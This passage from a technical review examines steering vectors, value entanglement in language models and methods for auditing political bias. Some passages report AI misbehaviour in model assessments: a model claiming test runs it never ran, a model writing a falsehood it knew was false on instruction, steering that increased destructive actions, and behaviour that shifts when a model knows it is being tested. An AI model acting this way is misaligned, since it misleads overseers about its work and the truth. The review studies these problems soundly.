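Prompting alone barely affected the quality of the summaries. In the larger models it controlled them about as well as steering did, so a developer with a large model may have little reason to add a vector. But good summaries don't show that the model's other opinions stayed the same, and in Anthropic's experiment prompts about abortion clearly changed answers about immigration. A researcher could test whether combining a prompt with a vector is more specific by adjusting the vector, the prompt and the combination until each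 moves views on abortion by the same amount, and then comparing how far each moves views on immigration.

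## What does the entanglement show about how values are stored?

Steering a model toward care can also raise its score for universalism, and turning up an anti-abortion feature made Claude 3 Sonnet choose more anti-immigration answers. These side effects alone don't show that models store such values and opinions together, because the effects have at least four possible explanations, which make different predictions.

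| Explanation | How the side effect arises | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | The model uses one direction for both values | The overlap survives well-matched contrasts, and removing the direction changes both judgments |
| Mixed contrast | The texts or instructions behind the vector differ in more than the target value | A cleaner contrast reduces the side effect, and two contrasts for the same value have different side effects |
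| Later interaction | The values are separate at the steered layer, and later layers combine them | The side effect persists after the experimenter subtracts the overlap |
| Scoring | The questionnaire or the judge confuses the two values | The side effect disappears with a different measure |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A vector for care could overlap with universalism inside the model, pick up some obedience from the prompts used to create it, and get an inflated score from a lenient judge. The asymmetric effects that Ong and colleagues measured suggest that shared directions don't fully explain the entanglement.

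### Moral judgment leaks into grammar and price

Care and universalism may reasonably overlap, so the explanations are easier to test on unrelated properties. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or a high price. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, each in four versions from flawless to full of errors. Another set paired the same actions with a background object at one of four price levels, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on a nurse's wrist. Every action appears at every level of grammar and price, so its morality doesn't predict either. People's moral and grammar ratings of the sentences were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

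In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages. The water sentence, as the paper quotes it, contains a small mistake ("retirement saving"), and people gave that version 4.95.

The model's price ratings were worse, with a correlation of 0.73 with morality and only 0.30 with the real price. This result is less convincing than the one for grammar, because the models rated the economic value of a whole sentence. A village's water supply is arguably worth more than the shoes of the person who paid for it, so a model that rated the deed instead of the object could have produced the same correlation.

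Not every model shows this confusion. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and some open models, such as Kimi K2.5, were close to the human level on both tests. The number of weights hardly predicted the effect, but models from the same family tended to have similar results. Most steering experiments use small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma models in this study were among those that confused the properties, so side effects in such models may be larger than in the strongest ones.

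Qwen confused morality with grammar before it produced any rating, so the confusion doesn't arise only when the model fills in a rating scale. Cho and colleagues built mean-difference vectors for morality, grammar and price, and projected each sentence's activations onto them. At the layer where the overlap was greatest, projections onto the moral and grammar vectors had a correlation of 0.75. The contrast pairs probably didn't cause this correlation, because the grammar vector came from pairs such as "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store", which have no moral content.

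Morality affected grammar ratings, but grammar barely affected moral ratings. A shared direction can produce this asymmetry if the sentences differ more in moral content than in grammar. Suppose the moral and grammar directions have a cosine of 0.3, and the sentences differ by 10 units in moral content but only 1 unit in grammar. Morality then shifts the grammar reading by up to 3 units, three times as much as grammar itself does, while grammar shifts the moral reading by only 0.3.

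The price readings are harder to explain this way. In Qwen, their correlation with the moral readings was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17, yet the model's final price ratings rose with morality. Someone looking only at layer 17 would have expected them to fall. Later layers must have reversed the relationship or used other information.

### Removing the moral direction, or flipping it

Cho and colleagues then intervened on the moral direction during the rating tasks. They changed the activation x to

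x′ = x − α(d·x)d

where d is the moral direction, with length one. If the moral reading d·x is 3, setting α to 1 brings it to 0, which removes the moral component. Setting α to 2 brings it to −3, which flips it. Plain removal had no reliable effect, even on moral ratings, so the team flipped the component instead.

Flipping the moral information in the middle layers of Qwen made moral ratings less accurate, as expected, but made grammar ratings more accurate. At the best layer, it also raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather did not change. These results are good evidence that moral information causes some of the errors in grammar and price ratings.

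The entanglement is weaker evidence that the moral information sits in a single direction, d. If the whole leak had passed through d, removing d should have stopped it, and flipping d should have reversed it, giving sentences about wicked acts higher grammar scores. The results make more sense if some of the moral information leaks through other directions. Suppose d contributes 1 unit of leak and other directions contribute another 1. Removing d leaves 1 unit, while flipping it gives −1 + 1 = 0. Cho and colleagues also suggest that the models may represent morality redundantly, though they are not certain why flipping d worked better than removing it.

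The researchers suspect the overlap begins with the word "good", which people apply to deeds, sentences and objects. Base models, which haven't had alignment training, also had correlated readings, so that training can't be the only cause.

### Moral foundations overlap without merging

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested how far models distinguish values that really are related. The study used probes for six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) in three OLMo models. Each probe learned to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones with similar length, structure and topic. If a model only detected that a text was about morality, the six probes would point in nearly the same direction, with cosines close to 1. The cosines would be close to 0 if the model represented each foundation independently.

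In a middle layer of the smallest model, probes for the moral foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another. Probes for six non-moral properties, built the same way, averaged 0.013. The model therefore represents the foundations as related but distinct.

It is less clear what the moral foundations share. The experiment compared them with sentiment, formality, grammar, tense, number and topic, which have little to do with one another, whereas the foundations are all kinds of moral concern. A set of related properties, such as six emotions or six sports, would have made a fairer comparison and might overlap just as much as the foundations do. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and that the experiment didn't control for this.

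The study shows how the choice of contrast can create overlap. When the six non-moral properties were all contrasted with one shared set of 40 neutral sentences, instead of each with its own matched set, their average cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53, twice that of the moral foundations. The model and the properties had not changed, but each direction now also contained whatever distinguished the neutral set from everything else. The fitting method also affected the overlap. At the first layer, mean-difference vectors for the foundations had an average cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for probe weights. Most of the steering vectors discussed so far are mean differences, and many use a common neutral baseline.

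Using OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson built one direction for each moral foundation from the original set of texts and another from an independent set of moral vignettes. The two directions for the same foundation had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations within the original set averaged 0.41. Two care directions built from different texts could therefore be less alike than care and loyalty directions built from the same texts. This is partly because five vignettes per foundation produce a noisy direction. Even so, a researcher who found that one care direction also moved loyalty could not assume that another care direction would do the same.

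Moral foundations theory separates care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. This division also roughly separates American liberals from conservatives, so a model that stored values this way would already link morality to politics. The probes showed no sign of the grouping, and the most stable pair, care and sanctity, came from opposite groups. But six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one in ten probability of arising by chance, which is too high for the test to have given a convincing positive result.

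The directions for single foundations also capture little of how a model represents a conflict between them. In the smallest model, Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, about 12 per cent of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations, compared with 4 per cent for unrelated pairs of foundations. Much of the rest may reflect the dilemmas' narrative style.

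The overlap appears early in training. In the smallest model, the average cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000 and then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to learn a general sense of moral content first and then gradually separate the foundations.

### Probes that predict but do not steer

Overlap between directions matters for side effects only if the model uses those directions. A test by Xu and colleagues gives reason for caution here. They trained a probe on each of five sets of questions, labelled deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality, and tested it on the other four. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe was right on 67 per cent of virtue questions, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51 per cent of justice questions, about the same as guessing.

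The team argues that a single direction for "acceptable" would have transferred about equally well to every set. This is plausible, but the questions are also phrased differently across sets, and the probes' predictions changed considerably when the team reworded questions without changing their meaning. The uneven transfer may therefore partly reflect which sets use similar templates.

Steering with the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical judgments more accurate. A researcher who measured only how often answers changed might have mistaken this for moral steering. Partial sharing between probes therefore can't explain a side effect of steering without further evidence. The model may still have usable directions for ethical theories, since a probe can be accurate without providing a good vector for steering.

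Xu and colleagues also found that models answered less consistently when the deontology and utilitarianism probes gave confident but conflicting predictions, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. This would fit a model that represents the theories separately before they compete. But hard questions might cause both the conflicting predictions and the inconsistency, and the analysis didn't control for difficulty.

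### Why behaviour alone cannot locate a value

Even when steering works, the vector may not be where the model stores the value. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical reason. For a small push, the change in the model's scores for each possible next word is approximately

Δo ≈ αJv

where J (the Jacobian) contains the rate at which each score changes with each number in the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, then Jv₀ = 0 and

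J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any amount of v₀ to the steering vector therefore gives a different vector with the same effect. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a push of (a, b) changes the only score by a + 2b. The pushes (2, 0) and (0, 1) both change it by 2, although they are perpendicular. Nobody could tell from the output which one corresponds to the model's own representation.

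The paper tested this on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which the paper calls negligible. In another test, two sentiment vectors for Llama had a cosine of −0.54 but produced similar sentiment scores, which would also happen if neither vector affected sentiment much.

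The appendix of *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* shows that the outputs differed greatly. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed Qwen's next-word scores about as much as steering had. For truthfulness, steering moved the scores by a distance of 113, and the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118. The trait classifiers didn't detect this because each one measured a single trait. The paper therefore shows that many vectors can have similar effects on a target while affecting the rest of the text differently, which is a narrower finding than complete equivalence. The optimised vectors that Abootorabi and colleagues tested behaved similarly. Measuring side effects can thus rule out some candidate vectors that have similar target scores.

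The extent of exact equivalence is also uncertain. J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one question may matter for another. The paper's estimate that most directions are inert comes from activations on 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, these can vary in at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 directions, so most of the space would look unused in any model.

Steering can still work, and values may still have a definite location. The paper calls the limitation "representational, not functional". Researchers can also use evidence other than the output. In the example with two numbers, if only the first number changes when the model reads ordinary moral text, then (2, 0) is a better candidate for the model's own representation than (0, 1), even though both have the same effect. Researchers could narrow the choice further by intervening at several layers or by requiring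 the same vector to work across very different prompts.

### Couplings created by training

The experiments so far test for links that already exist. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created new links, so they knew exactly where they came from. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents they had written about Ducky, an invented character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. This training alone did not make the model talk like a duck or discourage friendships.

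Steering the trained model toward the rubber-duck style made it discourage friendships in up to 70 per cent of answers. Steering a model that had not been trained on the documents had no such effect. The same happened with two other characters. Steering toward a love of owls brought out a love of acacia trees in up to 60 per cent of answers, and steering toward an interest in quantum mechanics brought out a wish to conquer humanity in up to 90 per cent.

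Hahm and colleagues then tested whether overlap between the two directions explained the side effects. At each layer, they subtracted the direction for the unwanted behaviour from the steering vector, as in the earlier example of stance and sentiment. The unwanted behaviour still appeared in up to 60 per cent of answers for Ducky, 70 per cent for the owl lover and 80 per cent for the would-be conqueror, so overlap at the steered layer can't fully explain the side effects.

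These percentages are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, with only ten evaluation questions for each behaviour, so the differences between them mean little. The contrast with the untrained model is much more convincing. The results fit well with an interaction in later layers, but the experiment doesn't observe one directly. Because many vectors can produce the same behaviour, subtracting one direction for "discourages friendships" may leave others in place. In Ducky's case, the generated text could also create the link, because once an answer sounds like a rubber duck, the model may pick up the character from its own words. This is less likely for the owl lover, since a question about trees gives the model no particular reason to mention owls.

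The links were fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues used further training instead of steering, teaching the model the behaviour from the documents brought out the linked behaviour in 49 to 93 per cent of answers. Teaching it a similar behaviour, such as a love of eagles, did so in at most 10 per cent.

Links could also form in a chain. The team added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, then trained the model only to explain science like a rubber duck. It recommended whisky in 64 per cent of answers, although no document mentioned both habits. If political opinions work similarly, a model could link gun rights with opposition to abortion because many texts connect each of them with the Republican Party, even if few texts discuss both. This would support the idea that side effects between political opinions reflect how opinions cluster in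 the training text. But real opinions go together much more loosely than Ducky's habits, so the links between them may be weaker.

### Values a model expresses with and without instructions

The instructions a researcher uses to make value vectors can also link them. Han and colleagues built two vectors for each value, one from answers given with such instructions and one from answers given without them, and found that the two pointed in partly similar directions. The instructions added a component that makes models more obedient, and this component was similar across values. The ten differences between prompted and unprompted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.476.

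Han and colleagues tested how much each vector depended on its overlap with the other by removing that overlap. The table shows how much steering raised the target value in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Steering vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free text (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
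| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept 73 per cent of its effect after the overlap was removed, while the unprompted vector kept 27 per cent. In free text, both kept about half. Plausibly, the component from the instructions helps a model choose the expected answer more than it helps the model write text that expresses the value. A questionnaire can therefore make the prompted vector look like a better representation of the value than it is, because the vector mixes the value with the effect of the instructions and the score counts both.

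Both remainders still had some effect in free text, so neither vector contains everything that can make a model express a value. The shared part is more likely to represent the value's meaning because, unlike the differences between the vectors, it roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle.

The two kinds of vector also seem to respond to different cues. According to automatically generated descriptions, units specific to the unprompted achievement vector respond to personal projects, effort and setbacks, while units specific to the prompted security vector respond to words such as "warning" and "threat". Steering with unprompted vectors also produced more varied text. Unprompted answers are therefore a better starting point for studying how a model normally represents a value.

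### Which claims about storage does the evidence permit?

In many small and medium-sized open models, moral value overlaps with other kinds of value. This claim has the best support, because Cho and colleagues found that morality affected grammar in both ratings and activations, and they reduced the effect by intervening. The stronger claim that these models have one direction for everything good does not fit the evidence. The moral foundations kept separate directions, and moral information seems to have affected grammar ratings by more than one route.

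The measured overlap between moral foundations, such as a cosine of 0.26, depends on the chosen sentences and the fitting method as well as the model. Using different neutral texts can make it much larger. Successful steering shows only that the model responds to a particular vector, not that the vector is the model's own representation of care or conservatism.

For abortion and immigration, nobody has yet separated the four explanations. A researcher could start by building a vector from pairs of statements for and against abortion, matched for speaker, tone and length. If this vector no longer changed answers about immigration, the original contrast would be the likely cause. If it still did, the researcher could subtract the immigration direction at the steered layer. If the side effect remained, the likely causes would be later layers, the generated text or an immigration direction that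 the subtraction had missed. Throughout, testing each issue with statements worded in opposite directions would guard against a scoring error.

The method of Hahm and colleagues could also test why a model's stances on abortion and immigration are linked. Researchers could train a model on documents about an invented country where opponents of abortion welcome immigrants, then steer it against abortion while it answers as a citizen of that country. If the link comes from how opinions cluster in text, the model's answers should become friendlier to immigrants.

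## Can steering be used to audit a model's political and moral values?

The claim that a chatbot has conservative values could mean at least four things: it gives conservative answers without intervention, someone can make it give such answers, it has a conservative tendency that it normally suppresses, or its developer trained such a tendency into it. Good evidence for one of these can be almost no evidence for another.

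| Question | What an auditor has to do | Can steering answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What stance does the model show by default? | Ask many questions in many wordings | No, because steering changes the default |
| What stance can someone push it to show? | Push it and measure how far it moves | Yes, for the kind of push tested |
| What stance does it hold but suppress? | Weaken whatever suppresses the stance and see what appears | Perhaps, with strict controls |
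| Did training put the stance there? | Compare the model with an earlier version of itself | Only as an aid to the comparison |

### Measuring the default

An auditor who steers a model needs a reliable baseline to compare the result with, but a model's default political stance is hard to measure. Debevc and colleagues gave eight open models the Political Compass Test in 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, answer format, order of the options and other factors. The score depended considerably on the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether a model reasoned in free text before choosing an answer.

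A single run of the test is therefore weak evidence of a model's views. Random answers produce economic scores with a variance of 3.91, or a standard deviation of about 2 points on a scale from −10 to 10, so a score of 2 could easily come from a model answering at random. A score near the centre is just as ambiguous, because a model that always picks the first option will also score there when researchers vary the order of the options.

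*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how political neutrality changes with the language of the prompt, gives an idea of how many questions an audit needs. Two sets of five prompts agreed well on the overall pattern across languages and topics (a correlation of 0.87). For one model, one language and one topic, the correlation was only 0.40. A standard formula estimates the reliability R of a set k times as large from the correlation r between the small sets:

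R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Raising the reliability from 0.398 to 0.9 would take about 13.6 times as many prompts, or 68 for every combination of model, language and topic. Making the model always choose its most probable word doesn't help much, because the variation comes from the wording of the prompts.

A model may also look more conservative in one language than in another because of how the test was translated. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the official version of the Political Compass in each language, and notes that these versions may not be equivalent.

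### A long way to the right

A model's default stance also affects how easily it seems to move. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) steered seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with prompts instead of vectors. They wrote 12 political personas (economic left, economic right, authoritarian and libertarian, each at three strengths) and gave every model 70 statements ten times under each persona and ten times without one.

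Judged by distance moved, the models appeared easier to steer right than left. The strongest right-wing persona moved them 52 points on average on a map with axes from 0 to 100, and the strongest left-wing persona moved them 38. But the models ended closer to the intended extreme with the left-wing persona, 7.9 points away compared with 11.5 for the right-wing one.

Suppose a model starts at 70 on an economic scale from 0 (furthest right) to 100 (furthest left). A left-wing prompt moves it 25 points to 95, and a right-wing prompt moves it 65 points to 5. Both times, it ends up 5 points from the requested extreme. Six of the seven models tested started on the left of both main axes, so they had further to go to reach the right. An auditor who reported only the distance moved could mistake the larger rightward shift for hidden sympathy with the right.

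The starting point doesn't explain every difference. On another axis, which runs from authority (0) to liberty (100), the models started at about 56. The strongest authoritarian persona moved them to about 6, and the strongest libertarian persona moved them to about 85. The authoritarian persona therefore brought them much closer to its extreme than the libertarian persona did, although they had started nearer the libertarian one. Perhaps the authoritarian persona was more forceful, or the questionnaire makes the libertarian extreme harder to reach. Bućan and colleagues conclude that the models were not more compliant in one direction, but this result doesn't rule out that they were.

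Stronger prompts didn't always move the models further. In five of the seven models, the most radical left-wing persona produced a less left-wing economic score than the intermediate one. Prompts that asked for a position on the economy and on government authority also moved every model on an axis from tradition to progress, which the prompts never mentioned. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved all seven into the traditional half of that axis.

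### Why being easy to push is weak evidence

All seven models moved in the requested direction under the strongest personas. A shift to the right doesn't reveal a hidden conservative lean, because by the same reasoning a shift to the left would reveal a hidden left-wing lean in the same model. Kim and colleagues moved essays both left and right along a single direction, as one would expect of a model that has learned to predict both parties' writing.

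The problem is one of probability. Suppose that a tenth of models have a hidden conservative lean, that a conservative vector moves 95 per cent of those models to the right, and that it also moves 90 per cent of the models with no such lean. After seeing a model move right, the probability that it has the lean is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

The experiment has raised the probability that the model has the lean from 10 to 10.5 per cent. An informative test needs a result that is common in models with the lean and rare in models without it.

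Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives an example of the difference. When a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) called for it, Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked, even though it had recognised in its reasoning that this was false. It complied partly because it judged the request to be low in harm. Its answer is therefore not evidence that it doubts the moon landing.

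Vectors are even harder to interpret than instructions in this respect. A model could refuse an instruction, but a vector changes the computation directly, so the content of the output may come from the texts the researcher used to build the vector.

### An audit of 53 traits

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used steering as an auditing tool on a larger scale. They built mean-difference vectors, which they call "persona vectors", for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The traits covered how a model behaves as a therapist, a schoolteacher, or an autonomous agent, as well as its general character. None was political, though the list included "ethical" and "evil".

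For each trait, the team steered at several layers with coefficients from 0 to 2.5, and a judge model scored how strongly the answers expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The scores sorted the traits into three groups:

- A trait is natural if the unsteered score is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- It is steerable if the unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds at least 10.
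- It is intractable if the score is low and steering adds little, or if the researchers can't build a usable vector.

All nine traits for agents, including "ethical", were natural in both models. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged 7 of the 17 therapist traits desirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural, and none of the ten undesirable traits were. Steering added most to traits such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's defaults reflect what its developers trained it toward, and that steering mainly brings out departures from those defaults.

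The second part of this conclusion follows partly from the scoring, because a trait that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points and so could never count as steerable. Zeng and colleagues also tested a shortcut based mainly on the unsteered score, and it gave the same label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. For most traits, then, the audit mainly measured default behaviour, which an auditor can measure without access to the model's activations.

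The labels "steerable" and "intractable" are also less informative than they sound. The team acknowledges that it didn't compare the persona vectors with random ones, so some gains of 10 points could come from perturbing the model at all, rather than from the persona vector's particular direction. A trait may be labeled intractable because the model is hard to steer on that trait or because the vector was bad. gpt-oss-20b graded the answers, including its own.

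The experiment on evil bears most closely on what a model suppresses. The ordinary gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil examples needed to build a vector, so Zeng and colleagues built it from a publicly available version that someone had retrained to put finishing a task above honesty and consent. They then added the vector to the ordinary model. At the best layer and strength, the average score for evil reached 61.6. The scores had a standard deviation of about 44, close to the largest possible with that average, so most answers were probably either very evil or not evil at all. Where the model still refused, its written reasoning often said that the answer was becoming harmful and then changed course.

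This shows that a safety-trained model can still produce evil text when someone alters its activations in the right way, but not that the model was hiding evil values. The retraining may have created or strengthened the direction, and the ordinary model may have supplied only the ability to write such text. The same would apply to a conservative vector taken from a model retrained on conservative essays.

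### Traces that training leaves behind

If the auditor has the model from before and after a stage of training, it's possible to look for what the training added. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple method. The team ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both versions of a model and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

δ = average of (h after training − h before training)

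at a middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the subject of the training. The team then translated δ into the words it made most likely, and also used it as a steering vector on 20 unrelated requests.

The steered text often directly reflected what the model had learned in training. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When it was steered with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "a cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request with remarks about high-growth stocks and tripling the risk.

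To measure how useful this is, the team gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both versions of the model. Across 33 specially trained models, this agent was compared with agents that could only ask questions. It did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim of the training and more than 30 times as well on specific details. This is good evidence that activation differences can reveal what a narrow round of training was about.

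The main caveat is that these were artificial test models, each trained on texts about a single subject, and the team suspects that the models overfitted to that subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model also learned the intended lesson less well. Developers normally train chatbots on widely varied material, so a political lean acquired that way might leave no readable trace. Finding a trace could therefore support a claim that someone trained a model on partisan texts, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that nobody did.

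Identifying the subject of a model's training is also different from identifying the stance it taught. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the agent described training in technical culinary instruction and scored 3 out of 5. It had identified the subject but apparently missed the falsehoods. Essays for and against immigration would share most of their vocabulary, so an auditor might learn that the training was about immigration without learning which side it took. Steering with δ could help if the auditor then asks the model about immigration and compares its answers to statements worded in opposite directions.

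Finally, the comparison shows only what changed in training between the two versions. If a model picked up its lean from the web text it was first trained on, both versions would have it and the subtraction would remove it.

### What a laboratory tests before release

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of political bias that used 1,350 pairs of prompts asking for help from opposing political perspectives. Another Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair had comparable depth and quality. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 94.9 per cent for its predecessor, and it refused 2.1 per cent of the requests, down from 5.1 per cent. The audit measures the model's default behaviour when users ask for help, so a model could treat both sides equally in it and still lean one way when asked for its own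 opinion.

Anthropic also examined the model's activations without changing them. A second network translated the activations into English descriptions, and an investigator looked for cases where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. In one case, the model claimed that its new strategy for a game had won test runs, but the descriptions indicated that it had never run them. The behaviours listed concern honesty, awareness of being tested and unauthorised actions, not politics.

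Laboratories have also used models' internals to study the causes of their behaviour. Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features, among other interpretability methods, for the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, steering toward positive emotions in the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview increased destructive actions and steering toward negative ones reduced them, which few people would have guessed from the vectors' labels. This matters for political audits because a vector for a political stance could also carry an emotional tone that changes behaviour for reasons unrelated to politics.

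Steering could also help auditors when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the card of the newer Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. In 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. Hundreds of matched political prompts look a lot like a test, so a model's apparent default could partly result from this awareness. An auditor could use steering to weaken the awareness, repeat the political questions and see whether the answers change.

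### Testing a claim of hidden conservatism

Suppose a chatbot with downloadable weights gives balanced answers about politics, and a critic claims that its training hides a conservative lean. The critic could test this by weakening the model's neutrality without pushing it in either political direction, then checking whether it mostly takes the conservative side. A shift to the right under a conservative steering vector would not support the claim, because a model without the lean would shift too.

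An auditor could try to build such a vector from two sets of answers, one that takes sides and one that stays neutral. If the first set contains equal numbers of liberal and conservative answers on each issue, left and right should roughly cancel in the average, leaving a direction for taking sides, or a commitment vector. They might not cancel if, for example, the conservative answers were blunter, and none of the experiments described so far has tested this design. The auditor should build a second commitment vector from different texts, since very different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

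To establish a baseline, the auditor asks the unsteered model about perhaps 20 issues, using dozens of wordings for each and including statements that put the issue in opposite terms. The auditor counts liberal, conservative, neutral, refused and irrelevant answers separately. The neutral answers are especially important because they may hide a suppressed view or reflect no view at all. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, the share of neutral answers without a persona ranged from 6.4 per cent in one model to 81.6 per cent in another. If the baseline leans left, the auditor also has to rule out the possibility that steering later moves the answers to the right only because it disrupts the model.

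**Prompts as a positive control.** The auditor next tells the model to answer as a conservative, then as a liberal, and then to pick a side. If the first two prompts don't produce clearly different scores, the questions can't detect a lean. The auditor also tries a persona of the same length with no political content, to check that a long prompt doesn't shift the answers by itself. One such persona moved the score of DeepSeek's model by 3.9 points, while the strongest political personas moved it by 37.8.

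Prompting doesn't necessarily draw out a trait as strongly as a model can express it. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, found that steering with mean-difference vectors brought out personality traits better than an established prompting method in 11 of 14 models. They measured each vector's strength in units based on the distance between the two sets of activations used to compute it, and increased the strength until the text was no longer fluent. An auditor whose vector does much worse than a prompt may have tuned it badly.

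A more demanding control is a copy of the chatbot that the auditor has trained to lean conservative and to hide it. If the commitment vector doesn't expose the lean in this copy, a negative result for the original is very little evidence that the original has no hidden lean. The training data should include plenty of ordinary text, so that the copy's lean isn't unrealistically easy to detect.

**Random and competing vectors.** In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show why an auditor needs several kinds of control vector. They steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and compared the result with 960 other vectors. They adjusted the vectors' lengths so that each one disturbed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. This is fairer than giving every vector the same length, because a length that is harmless in one direction can be disruptive in another.

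The real vector raised the score by 4.23. The 320 random vectors raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5 per cent as much. Random vectors point either way equally often, so their effects should average zero if only direction matters. Their average was clearly above zero, so just disturbing the model was enough to raise the score. Reversing the real vector lowered the score by 3.90, so that vector's effect depended mostly on direction.

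Vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real one still had 73 per cent of its effect. Another 320 vectors came from the original examples with the labels of randomly chosen pairs swapped. Four of these beat the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8 to it. Swapping labels is a common way to make a control, but it can produce a near copy of the original vector. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how similar the controls are to the real vector.

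In three of four tests, the vector made the model more accurate when the user was wrong but less accurate when the user was right. It had apparently made the model more inclined to contradict people rather than more truthful. In the political audit, statements worded in opposite directions similarly help distinguish a change in political stance from a general tendency to agree or disagree.

A vector for bluntness, built the same way from texts without political content, would be a useful control for the commitment vector. If adding it moves the answers just as far politically to the right, style is the more likely explanation for the shift. The auditor can also add vectors for liberal and conservative views and use each as a control for the other, as in the competing-target test.

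**Doses and layers.** The auditor uses one set of issues to choose perhaps three layers and three relative doses, then reports results for all nine combinations on a second set. Reversing the commitment vector should make the model take sides less often. A lean that appears at only one layer, or only when the text is becoming incoherent, deserves little trust.

### A spillover index

The auditor should also choose which side effects to measure before steering, to avoid the temptation to report only the ones that look good. The list should include factual accuracy on politically useful questions, refusal of harmful requests, agreement with the user, sentiment, length and fluency. Opinions on taxes, guns and abortion are part of the target here because the claim is about conservatism in general. They would count as side effects if the claim were only about immigration.

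One simple spillover index divides the average side effect by the change in the target:

I = [(1/n) × Σ|zᵢ|] / |z_target|

Each z is the change in a score divided by that score's standard deviation across different wordings before steering. This puts answer length and political stance on a common scale. Here is an invented result for five side effects.

| Measure | Change (z) |
|---|---|
| Conservative share of answers that take a side (target) | +1.5 |
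| Accuracy on facts about tax and immigration | −0.2 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | −0.6 |
| Agreement with the user | +0.3 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.1 |
| Length | +0.9 |

The average side effect is 2.1/5 = 0.42, so the index is 0.42/1.5 = 0.28. An average can hide a serious problem, so the auditor should also report the largest ratio (0.6, for length) and each change separately. In this example, the drop in refusals would worry most people more than the extra length.

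The index has no natural threshold. It is most useful for comparing a vector with a prompt that moves the target equally far. Random vectors may hardly move the target, and dividing by a number near zero gives a huge and meaningless index, so for them it's better to compare only the average side effect. Because the formula ignores signs, random variation in the scores will always push the index above zero.

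### What would refute the claim?

The critic and the auditor have to agree beforehand on how large a lean would count. If they settle on 60 per cent, the claim is that when the model takes a side on the chosen issues, it takes the conservative one at least 60 per cent of the time.

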